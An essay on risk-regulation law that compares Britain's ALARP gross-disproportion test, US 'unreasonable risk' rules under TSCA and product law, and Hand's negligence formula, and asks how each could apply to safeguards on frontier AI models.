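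The result can also depend on whether the operator counts a saving as a reduction in cost or as a safety benefit. Suppose a safety valve would save £100,000 in expected damage to the plant. HSE wants the operator to subtract that saving from the cost of the valve. If the operator instead counted it as a safety benefit, it would multiply the saving by the factor, and a factor of 10 would raise the amount it had to spend by £1 million.

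Also, in its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE discounts future costs at 3.5 percent a year but future safety benefits at an effective 1.5 percent, on the grounds that people value safety more as they get richer. A death prevented in 20 years therefore counts for about 74 percent of one prevented today, while a pound spent in 20 years counts for about 50 percent of one spent today.

Finally, the operator varies its assumptions to see whether the answer changes. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for the division that oversaw major industrial hazards, warns that an estimated accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The checklist calls for a margin as large as the uncertainty. If the inputs could be off by a factor of three, a cost above the ceiling but less than three times as high is not a convincing reason to refuse the measure.

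### Choosing the factor

The courts have never given authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross. HSE has no algorithm for it either and leaves it to case-by-case judgment. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE had submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The major-hazards division tied the factor to the level of risk. The factor is at least 1 and possibly 2 close to the broadly acceptable region, and at least 10 at the upper limit. In between, inspectors use professional judgment. HSE told them to insist on any measure with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 2 or less, because 2 may not differ significantly from 1 given the uncertainty. At £1 million per death, an operator near the bottom of the tolerable region might have to spend £2 million to prevent one expected death, and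 an operator near the top £10 million or more. HSE was not entirely settled on the top figure, since the checklist calls a factor above 10 unlikely in the explosion example, whereas the division's guidance treats 10 as a minimum at the upper limit.

### The charge of double counting

Economists have found this multiplier hard to reconcile with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a safety improvement only if it costs no more than it is worth. As Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) explain in *ALARP*, some regulators read ALARP as requiring improvements that cost substantially more. If £20 million could prevent either one death at a chemical works or ten on the roads, spending it on the chemical works would result in nine more deaths. This objection is strongest for public money, since a private company excused from a safety improvement will not spend the savings on road safety.

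A narrower complaint is that the factor counts the same caution twice. One way it might do so is by allowing for uncertainty that the risk estimate already reflects. HSE asks operators for "cautious best estimates," which tend to be high even before the factor is applied. An analyst who averages over several possible probabilities has also allowed for uncertainty. Suppose three equally credible experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Their average is about 1 in 300, which comes almost entirely from the most pessimistic expert. Multiplying that average by 10 would give that expert's estimate more weight than it deserves.

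The other is through aversion to disaster. The value of preventing a fatality is based on what people will pay to reduce risk, so it already reflects how much they dislike that risk.

Defenders of the factor can reasonably reply that the official value leaves out the damage a disaster does beyond the deaths themselves. That value comes from road safety, where people die one or two at a time, and it measures what individuals would pay to reduce a small risk to themselves. HSE says it gives more weight to consequences such as a major explosion in a built-up area.

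The reply on uncertainty is less complete. An estimate tends to be too low because it covers only the accidents that analysts thought of. The operator also usually makes the estimate, and a low number saves it money. Both are reasons for a margin, but that margin should shrink as the evidence improves, whereas HSE's factor varies mainly with the level of risk. This fits better with the argument that people who already bear a high risk for someone else's benefit have a stronger claim to protection. A regulator writing a rule for AI would do better to state separate allowances for uncertainty, disaster and fairness, because a single factor of 10 doesn't show how much it allows for each.

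### The challenge to the word "gross"

British lawyers also disagree about whether the disproportion has to be gross. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 case on hearing loss at work, Lord Mance of the Supreme Court called the test an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) reports that some people regard his remark as binding and others do not. It calls Britain an international outlier and recommends that the law instead require what is "proportionate", taking into account the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it might affect, the cost, and whether the measure would prevent a desirable activity. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that his law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed substantively the same test to the Taskforce.

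The Taskforce gives several examples of waste. During the British assessment of one reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Inspectors also questioned how high the design lifted spent fuel, and one of the alternatives they raised needed a ramp structure 230 meters long. But the Taskforce calls the alternatives to the original lifting arrangement grossly disproportionate, so the existing test, properly applied, would have ruled them out. It also finds that nuclear operators make little use of cost-benefit analysis and often add controls because arguing with the regulator would take more effort. This evidence supports doing the calculation more often, but gives much less support to removing the margin for safety.

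In March 2026 the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define gross disproportion in legislation for nuclear employers, with a consultation by the summer and completion by the end of the year. Wangmo reported in September that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption and play down safety risks. The nuclear regulator expects to publish revised safety principles in December, according to NIA's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026), and HSE is reviewing the ALARP guidelines it wrote for inspectors in 2001. A legislature that copied the British test into AI law now would be adopting a test that Britain may soon change.

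### A safeguard for a frontier model

Suppose an AI developer could adopt a safeguard that would cut the yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard would prevent 10 expected deaths a year, which is worth £20 million at a round £2 million per death. With a disproportion factor of 10, the test would require the developer to adopt the safeguard at any cost up to £200 million a year.

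The death toll and the value per death are fairly easy to argue about, and a twofold error in either only doubles or halves the answer. The probability is much less certain, and the table shows how the answer changes if its estimate is 100 times too high or too low.

| True cut in yearly probability | Expected deaths prevented a year | Highest required cost, factor 1 | Highest required cost, factor 10 |
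|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | £200,000 | £2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | £20 million | £200 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | £2 billion | £20 billion |

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest cut in probability that makes a safeguard compulsory:

Δp = C / (DF × N × V)

For a safeguard that costs £200 million a year, this is 1 in 1,000 without a disproportion factor and 1 in 10,000 with a factor of 10. Applying a factor of 10 has the same effect as assuming that the safeguard removes ten times as much risk as the analysts estimated. It protects the public against a tenfold underestimate, which is about the error that HSE expected in industrial accident frequencies, but not against a hundredfold one.

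The checklist's rule about margins makes matters worse. If the probability could be 100 times higher than the estimate, a developer could convincingly refuse the safeguard only by showing that it cost more than £20 billion a year. Almost nothing short of withdrawing a very profitable model would cost that much. Under HSE's guidance for major hazards, inspectors set the calculation aside and invoke the precautionary principle when there is a plausible reason to fear serious harm and the science is too uncertain to rule a measure out on cost.

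The formula fails for AI catastrophes whose severity looks infinite. If the loss is infinite, every safeguard that reduces its probability at all is worth an infinite amount, whatever the disproportion factor. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, proposes ALARP as a way to handle such cases, but it can help only if it is used to ask which precautions remain available and why the developer has not taken them.

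In Britain, the example would probably fail HSE's upper limit on risk before the gross disproportion test applied. Extending HSE's limit for a 50-death accident along a slope of minus one gives a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills 100,000. A model with a removable risk of 1 in 10,000 is at least a thousand times above that. A model exactly at the limit would cause an expected 0.01 deaths a year from such events, and the test would require the developer to spend at most £200,000 a year to eliminate them. In the British system, the upper limit therefore provides nearly all the protection against very large disasters, and the gross disproportion test adds only cheap measures. A law that adopted the test without a limit would rely on it much more than Britain does.

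### What counts as a sacrifice

For an AI developer, the direct costs of a safeguard, such as staff, testing and computing power, are the easiest to assess. HSE would count them, but only for a version of the safeguard that is fit for purpose, without unnecessary extras. It would ignore whether the developer could afford them, so that all firms compete on equal terms and a struggling laboratory could not skip a safeguard that a rich one had to adopt.

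Delay is harder to account for. Under the checklist, an operator can count the full value of production it loses for good, but only the interest, plus some extra running costs, on production it postpones. For example, oil left in the ground during platform repairs can still be extracted later. Suppose a model would earn £2 billion a year in profit for two years, and a safeguard delays its release by three months. If a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, the developer loses £500 million. If the model can start and finish three months later, the developer loses two years' interest on £500 million, or about £36 million at 3.5 percent. With the earlier example's limit of about £400 million over two years on the safeguard's cost, the developer could refuse the safeguard if the profit were lost for good, but not if it were only delayed.

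Frontier models go out of date quickly, so most delays probably do destroy profit. But under the checklist, an operator should also show that it could not have scheduled the work for when the plant would be idle anyway. A developer that left its safety testing until the week before release would have trouble counting the whole delay as a cost of safety.

The biggest departure from industrial practice concerns the effect on users. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions will also refuse some legitimate ones. Under the checklist, an operator counts reductions in risk to everyone but only its own costs. The developer could therefore include lost subscriptions but not a vaccine researcher's month of delay.

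This imbalance does little harm at a chemical works, where the owner pays for almost everything. AI safeguards put much of their burden on users, and a test that ignored that burden would require some safeguards that leave society worse off. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the principle to neural networks and other complex models in engineering, includes a model's downstream benefits in its measure of risk and warns that too much pessimism blocks useful technology. The Taskforce similarly proposes considering whether a precaution would prevent a desirable activity. If a precaution moves risk onto other people, HSE's existing rules let an operator subtract the added risk from the benefit, but only as far as the operator controls that risk. A developer could use this rule where a filter directly caused harm, for instance by blocking urgent medical advice.

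Developers are likely to argue hardest for counting business lost to rivals as a cost of a safety measure. When a customer switches companies, one gains roughly what the other loses, so the switch is a cost to the firm that loses the customer but not to society. HSE does not let operators subtract gains that depend on the state of the market from the cost of a measure, so it would be consistent to exclude losses that depend on the market too. If the same duty binds all developers, much of the loss disappears anyway.

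Society does lose if the customer moves to a more dangerous model. HSE addressed a similar problem with railways, where raising fares may drive some passengers into cars, which are less safe. HSE does not expect a railway to take that into account, because the railway cannot control how people choose to travel, but it considered it quite proper for the government to consider the effect. On this reasoning, a developer could not refuse a safeguard on the grounds that criminals would use a competitor's model, although a legislature could weigh that point when deciding whether to require the safeguard.

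National rivalry is a different case, because a government may see a lost lead over another country as a real loss to the public. The Ministry of Defence (2013) lists "capability" alongside money, time and trouble among the sacrifices it weighs against risk. A government could reasonably count lost capability the same way for AI used in defense. If commercial developers could do so for their own products, almost any delay would count as a loss to national security, and the companies with the most to gain would be the ones estimating that loss.

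### Applying the test to each safeguard

The test's focus on single precautions is the part that transfers most easily to AI. The July FRONTIER Act judged a model as a whole, so the developer in the earlier example could skip a $10 million safeguard worth an expected $30 billion a year. Under the gross disproportion test, the developer would have to adopt that safeguard, however large the model's benefits were. HSE requires operators to adopt every reasonably practicable measure, and does not let them choose a significantly cheaper option that protects people less.

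Judging overlapping safeguards separately can make too many of them compulsory. Suppose, in the £200 million example, that a filter and an identity check would each cut the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000 if used alone, but by only 1.2 in 10,000 if used together. Each costs £150 million a year, so both pass if judged separately. But once the filter is in place, the identity check removes only another 0.2 in 10,000, so it is compulsory only if it costs no more than £40 million a year. HSE's guidance addresses this by having operators assess combinations of measures against the same starting point.

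HSE accepts that a precaution may be reasonably practicable for a new plant but not for an old one, because refitting costs more. The same is true of a model, and once anyone can download its weights, the developer may not be able to add a safeguard, so the developer has to apply the test before release. The duty continues after release, and new technology can make a higher standard practicable. HSE's guidance allows a precaution to be relaxed only in exceptional cases, such as when a substance turns out to be far less toxic than people thought. A rival's decision to release a similar model without safeguards would not obviously qualify.

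The presumption in favor of safety also carries over, and it has already attracted interest in Europe. The European Commission's draft AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible." *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticized this draft and suggested ALARP as a compromise between that wording and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible." ALARP has a stopping point, which a duty to do everything possible lacks, because a developer can always refuse one more class of questions or run one more month of tests.

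The test resolves more disagreements about inexpensive safeguards than about expensive ones. At a factor of 10, a measure that costs £1 million a year is compulsory in every row of the table, so a developer and a regulator whose risk estimates differ ten-thousandfold would both have to accept it. Withholding a model that earns billions is compulsory in one row and grossly disproportionate in the others. The British test can therefore settle many arguments about filters, access controls and extra testing. But whether it allows a model to be released at all, which was the question in SB 1047's ban, depends almost entirely on who estimates the probability.

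## Unreasonable risk in US chemical and product law

Britain's ALARP duty weighs the cost of each precaution. American law on chemicals and consumer products uses the phrase "unreasonable risk," and since the 1970s Congress has taken two approaches to cost. Under the first, regulators weigh cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, so a sufficiently valuable product never presents an unreasonable risk. Under the second, they judge the danger alone and consider cost only when choosing a remedy. The two approaches could give opposite answers about whether a dangerous but very profitable frontier model presents an unreasonable risk.

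### When the finding included cost

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) began with a 1971 report by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body. The council wanted the government to act before chemicals did damage, and to stop allowing "the entire population or the entire environment to be used as a laboratory" (McLean 2020, *Three Years After*). The bill the Nixon administration proposed that year would have weighed each substance's benefits against its harms.

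The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict or ban a chemical already on the market if it found that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a legal history of the act, notes that Congress did not define the term but required EPA to consider the economic consequences of a restriction as well as the chemical's effects on health. A House committee explained that the finding meant balancing the probability and severity of harm against the benefits society would lose under the restriction. The July FRONTIER Act takes much the same approach when it compares a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk.

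EPA chose asbestos as its test case. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned all but the most essential uses. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the ban.

The average looked reasonable, but the judges examined the products separately and found some of the bans extremely expensive:

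| Banned product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Asbestos shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Asbestos roof coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |

The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill about twice as many Americans over the same 13 years.

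They also held that EPA had ignored the act's requirement to choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy. The act listed possible measures, from warning labels to a total ban. EPA had compared the ban with doing nothing, but the court required it to estimate how many lives the milder measures would save, and at what cost. EPA could impose a ban only after showing that those measures would be inadequate.

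EPA had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000 and described later ones as unquantified benefits. Asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure, so this left out a large part of the case for the ban. The court accepted that unquantified benefits could "tip the balance in close cases," but refused to let EPA use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost. It also faulted the agency for not studying whether cars with asbestos-free brake linings would have more fatal crashes.

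### The dispute over why the ban failed

EPA did not reissue the ban, and it never again tried to use its power under the original 1976 law to ban a chemical already on the market. Many officials, environmental groups and legislators blamed the cost-benefit requirement. They argued that if a ten-year study could not justify banning asbestos, EPA had no hope of regulating anything else.

Rothschild went through EPA's archives and came to a different conclusion. She blames the agency's refusal to fully quantify the harms and put a dollar value on the benefits, and its long dispute with the White House budget office over whether EPA or the workplace safety regulator should deal with asbestos. She thinks EPA could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had.

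Her argument is convincing for the ban as a whole, since the average cost per life was modest even on EPA's incomplete count, but it is harder to make for every product. Even at the lowest cost estimate, the ban on asbestos pipe would have had to save about 26 lives instead of 3 to cost $5 million per life. Counting deaths after 2000 and nonfatal illness would have narrowed that gap but perhaps not closed it.

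### The 2016 reform

Democrats in Congress accepted the usual explanation, and when Congress amended the act in 2016, their top priority was to remove cost from the finding. In return, Republicans won broader federal power to override state chemical laws. EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering "costs or other nonrisk factors." It must also consider people who are more exposed or more susceptible than most, such as workers and pregnant women. The reform also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement.

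Once EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must regulate the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable. Cost is one of the factors it considers when choosing among measures. Suppose a chemical poses twice the risk that EPA considers reasonable. A warning label would cost $1 million and barely change the risk, while ventilation for $50 million or a ban for $400 million would each reduce it enough. EPA may choose ventilation over the ban because ventilation is cheaper, but it may not choose the label. Under the 1976 act, EPA could have decided that removing the risk was not worth $50 million and that the risk was therefore not unreasonable.

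EPA can still allow a dangerous use because of its benefits, but only through a time-limited exemption. It may grant one if the use is critical and has no feasible safer alternative, if a restriction would significantly disrupt the economy, national security or critical infrastructure, or if the use provides a substantial benefit to health or safety compared with the alternatives. The agency must explain the exemption publicly and attach conditions to protect people while it is in effect.

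### From toxicity data to a finding

With cost excluded, EPA needs another way to decide when a risk is too high. For cancer, it estimates the risk per unit of exposure from studies of animals or exposed workers, then multiplies that by people's exposure. It generally compares the result with a lifetime benchmark of 1 in 10,000 for workers and a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 for the public. For example, if each part per million (ppm) of a vapor in workplace air adds a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, workers who breathe 20 ppm face an added risk of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the benchmark.

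EPA's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 over a 40-year career averages 1 in 400,000 a year. HSE's upper limit for workers is 400 times higher, but it covers all the hazards of a job rather than one chemical.

For harms other than cancer, EPA calculates a margin of exposure:

margin of exposure = concentration at which harm appears in studies / concentration that people breathe

EPA compares this margin with a benchmark, which it calculates by multiplying several uncertainty factors. One factor might be 10, because some people are more sensitive than others, and another might be 3, because the study found harm even at the lowest dose tested. The benchmark is then 30, and a margin below that suggests an unreasonable risk. EPA does not rely on either kind of benchmark alone, and also considers how severe the harm is, how many people are exposed and how good the data are.

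EPA applied this method to methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers whose vapor can make people lose consciousness and die. For 15-minute exposures, it started from a concentration of about 480 ppm, based on effects on the nervous system, and divided by a required margin of 30 to get a limit of 16 ppm. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the existing short-term limit under workplace safety law is 125 ppm, which leaves a margin of only about 4.

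EPA based its long-term exposure limit of 2 ppm on liver damage. *More Musings on Unreasonable Risk*, by the law firm Keller and Heckman, explains that an adult who breathed this concentration 250 days a year for 40 years would be unlikely to suffer any ill effects. The firm compares the limit with federal drinking water goals, which are contaminant levels that pose no known or expected risk to health and include a margin of safety. It asks whether "unreasonable" still means anything more than "expected" if EPA finds an unreasonable risk at any exposure above such a level.

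This objection is serious because the word "unreasonable" implies that some risks are reasonable, and a regulator that cannot consider cost can allow reasonable risks only through its choice of benchmark. A cancer benchmark of 1 in 10,000 leaves some risk in place, but a limit at which hardly anyone is harmed leaves very little.

### The methylene chloride ruling

In 2020 EPA found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride it examined, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. It later replaced these separate findings with a single finding for the whole chemical. Its 2024 rule banned 40 uses and allowed 13 under strict controls.

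On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out both the rule and the finding in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. Jones reports that the court required a separate judgment for each use. The court also held that EPA lacked substantial evidence for its assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) notes that "substantial evidence" is a stricter standard than the standard for most federal agencies, and that the court would not let EPA dismiss information in its record without a strong justification. EPA had already told the court in May 2025 that it would no longer defend two of its positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

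The ruling supports Rothschild's warning that other methods of deciding when to regulate need much the same information and value judgments as cost-benefit analysis. EPA lost in 1991, when its finding of unreasonable risk included cost, and again in 2026, when it did not, both times largely because of how it had handled the evidence. A newer asbestos ban, from 2024, has survived so far on procedural grounds. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), the same court dismissed all the challenges on November 19 because no challenger had shown a right to sue.

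EPA is also rewriting its general procedure for risk evaluations. The current version, *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), restates that cost plays no part in the unreasonable-risk finding. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026) explains that the proposed revision would abandon the whole-chemical approach and let EPA leave out uses and exposures that are unlikely to create an unreasonable risk. EPA planned to finish the revision in April 2026, but it was still incomplete in the middle of the year. A commentary in the National Law Review predicted a final version before the end of 2026.

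According to the same commentary, the 2024 procedure forbids EPA to lower its exposure estimates by assuming that workers use protective equipment, and the revision would have EPA consider information about the use of such equipment. The change could alter many findings. EPA recently decided to regulate 11 uses of 1,3-butadiene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber, to protect workers. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene* points out that the conclusions behind this decision do not account for protective equipment.

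An AI regulator would likewise have to choose whether to assess a model's risk with its safeguards working or without them. A developer would want credit for filters that block dangerous requests, much as a factory owner wants credit for giving workers respirators. The regulator could require evidence from real use, such as how often testers and customers get past the filters, rather than assume that safeguards always work or always fail. Developers should get little credit for filters on a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the filters.

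### How much evidence a ban needs

Workplace safety law also treats danger and cost as separate questions. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered its limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so exposure should be as low as feasible. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, and that OSHA had to show that benzene posed a "significant risk" at the existing limit before lowering it.

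Stevens gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor to be significant. OSHA has since treated one in a thousand over a working lifetime as a guide to which risks are significant.

The examples leave a very wide gap and use different units, since one is the risk of a single drink and the other is the risk of a long habit. If each of the roughly 226 million Americans in 1980 had taken one such drink a day, about 80 a year would have died from a risk that Stevens considered plainly insignificant.

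Stevens wrote that the finding did not require certainty. It was not a "mathematical straitjacket," and OSHA could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them. In 1981, the Court held that OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits when it sets limits for toxic substances, since Congress had already decided that the limits should be as strict as feasible. OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit for benzene in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk. In the benzene case, Justice William Rehnquist objected more basically that Congress had left the hardest choice, how to weigh safety against its cost, to an agency without giving it any usable instruction. SB 1047's undefined ban would have left a similar choice to the courts.

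In consumer product law, cost does count in deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) may set a standard only if the standard is "reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury." Courts have read this as requiring the commission to weigh the likelihood and severity of injury against the burden on manufacturers and consumers. *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive Corp. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Roney, 1978) concerned swimming pool slides. Adults who went down headfirst ran a 1 in 10 million risk of a spinal injury that could paralyze them. The court set aside the requirements for warning signs and a ladder chain because the commission had too little evidence that they would prevent such rare injuries.

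Four years later the commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam, insulation that released formaldehyde into homes and schools. It had measured the gas in houses and laboratories, investigated complaints from residents, and used a rat study to estimate that the foam might cause up to 51 extra cancers per million people exposed. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban for lack of substantial evidence, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). The judges objected that many of the houses tested belonged to people who had complained. They also thought that a single experiment with 240 rats was too small to support a precise estimate of human cancer risk, and noted that 20 more or fewer rats with tumors would have changed the result drastically.

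In its request for a rehearing, the CPSC replied that a second animal study closely agreed with the first, and that the court was wrong to require precise estimates of cancer risk. The reply is persuasive as policy, because a real risk can be hard to measure. But the ban ended when the US Solicitor General declined to appeal. According to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, he told the commission that his decision did not reflect disagreement with the merits of the ban.

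Suppose an AI regulator banned a model because 30 novices with access to it planned a dangerous laboratory procedure better than 30 without it. The developer could make nearly the same argument as in *Gulf South*, that the sample is small and a few different results could change the conclusion. The regulator would also have to infer real-world deaths from success in a planning exercise, which is a larger inference than from tumors in rats to tumors in people.

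### A cost-blind finding for AI models

Separating danger from cost, as the 2016 reform did, would still improve on the AI bills that combine them. Suppose a law modeled on the reformed TSCA used HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 as its benchmark. The earlier example of an AI model with a 4 percent yearly chance of catastrophe passed the July FRONTIER Act's test, but it would fail this one regardless of its earnings. Even with the $10 million safeguard, its risk would be 50 times the benchmark, so its developer would have to do more. Cost would matter in choosing between, for example, stronger filters and a release limited to vetted customers, if both would bring the risk below the benchmark.

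This arrangement would also make disagreements easier to follow. A regulator that allowed a dangerous model for the sake of medical research would have to say that the model was dangerous and grant it an exemption with an end date. Under a combined test, it could just report that the risk was reasonable. But the exemptions would need narrow wording, because TSCA's grounds for exemption include national security and disruption to the economy, and a leading AI developer could claim both for almost any product.

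Drafters would have to decide which benefits count as reductions in risk. A model that helps attackers break into computer networks may also help defenders repair them. If it prevents more damage than it causes, that effect belongs in the risk finding, just as the danger of replacing asbestos brakes with worse ones belonged in the assessment of asbestos. The finding should exclude revenue from the model, which would give developers good reason to describe commercial benefits as safety benefits. A regulator should therefore require the same quality of evidence for claimed reductions in risk as for the risk itself.

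EPA's use-by-use method transfers less well to AI. EPA can ban a solvent in paint strippers and still allow it in a closed factory process because the solvent's uses are known. A general-purpose model has no list of known uses, and the same knowledge of virology can help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. A regulator could set different terms for different kinds of customers, but it could not assess every use separately.

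EPA's benchmarks do not transfer to AI capabilities. EPA could set a limit of 16 ppm for methylene chloride because it had a measurable dose, a concentration at which harm appeared, and some experience of how much human sensitivity varies. A model's score on a biology test is not a dose, and nobody has observed the score at which mass-casualty attacks begin, so there is no starting point from which to calculate a margin. Dividing the score by 30 would also be meaningless, because a model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly is not 30 times as dangerous as one that answers 2 percent. EPA's cancer benchmarks, like HSE's limits on individual risk, also leave out disasters that kill many people at once.

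TSCA's rules for new chemicals are a closer match for an unreleased model, which, like a new chemical, has no record of harm. Under the 1976 act, a company notified EPA before making a new chemical and could usually go ahead if the agency did nothing within 90 days. Since 2016, EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical. If it finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk," production may start. If it lacks the information for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order that restricts or prohibits the chemical to the extent necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. Missing evidence therefore leads to restrictions on a new chemical, but usually not on one already on the market. As with existing chemicals, EPA may not consider cost when making the finding.

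EPA often has no toxicity tests for a new chemical, so it predicts the hazard from chemicals with a similar structure. An AI regulator could likewise compare a new model with its predecessors, but the predecessors' safety record would provide little evidence about a capability they lacked.

The slow pace of regulation is another obstacle. The act gives EPA about three years to evaluate an existing chemical and up to two more to write a rule, and the agency often takes longer. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that EPA is under a court order to finish ten evaluations by December 31, 2026, and must still propose rules for 14 chemicals. Asbestos was still on the market decades after the first attempt to ban it, but a frontier model may be obsolete before a three-year evaluation is finished.

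## Weighing precautions against expected loss in negligence law

SB 1047 combined its ban with a duty of reasonable care, and American negligence law has a formula for that duty, which comes from an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. The *Anna C*, a barge loaded with government flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier, and its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. After a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines, a group of barges broke loose, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

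Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. He wrote that the answer depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the loss if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that the January days were short, the wartime harbor was crowded, and tugs were constantly moving barges, so it was fair to expect an attendant aboard during working hours. The barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

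### One precaution at a time

Suppose an unattended barge has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking loose on any given day and would cause $25,000 of damage if it did. The expected loss is $50 a day. An attendant who costs $15 a day and cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000 reduces the expected loss to $5. That saves $45 for $15, so the owner would be negligent not to hire one. A second attendant, at the same cost, might reduce the expected loss from $5 to $2, a saving of only $3, so the owner doesn't have to hire another.

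If a court judged the two attendants as a package, they would cost $30 and save $48, and the owner would have to hire both. The formula therefore works properly only when applied to each additional precaution, with P as the amount by which that precaution reduces the probability of loss. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb used similar reasoning in 2002 to show that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on information security, because each further dollar removes less risk than the last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to controls on AI agents, though the 37 percent limit is useful only to a company that knows its expected loss.

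In theory, the same method works for a catastrophe. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so an event that kills 100,000 people is a loss of about $1 trillion. A safeguard that cuts the event's yearly probability by 1 in 10,000 is worth about $100 million a year. Under Hand's formula, a developer would have to adopt the safeguard if it cost $60 million a year but not if it cost $300 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt it at any cost up to about $1 billion a year.

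In practice the two countries are closer than that, because British officials put a much lower value on preventing a death. In the earlier example, the British ceiling for the same safeguard was £200 million. A legislature that combined the British factor with the American value would get a rule several times stricter than Britain's, perhaps without meaning to.

Britain and the United States also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under *Edwards*, the owner bears it, but in an American negligence suit the injured person usually has to identify a precaution that the defendant skipped and show that it would have prevented the harm. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the defendant therefore tends to lose in Britain but win in the United States.

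### How courts use the formula

Law professors discuss the formula far more than juries do. Richard Posner made it famous in the 1970s by arguing that negligence law as a whole follows its logic. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, names the formula's three considerations as the main factors in reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. But judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, without mentioning the formula.

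Hand wrote in 1940 that these factors are practically impossible to quantify. Posner, by then a judge, conceded in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987) that the parties seldom give juries the necessary numbers, so juries must rely on intuition.

A jury may punish a company for weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected loss. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more if it had analyzed costs and benefits before declining a safety improvement. An AI developer that wrote down a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death and then rejected a $300 million safeguard would have followed Hand's formula correctly, but its memo would probably be the plaintiffs' best evidence. Under SB 1047's care factors, by contrast, documenting risk rigorously would have counted in a developer's favor.

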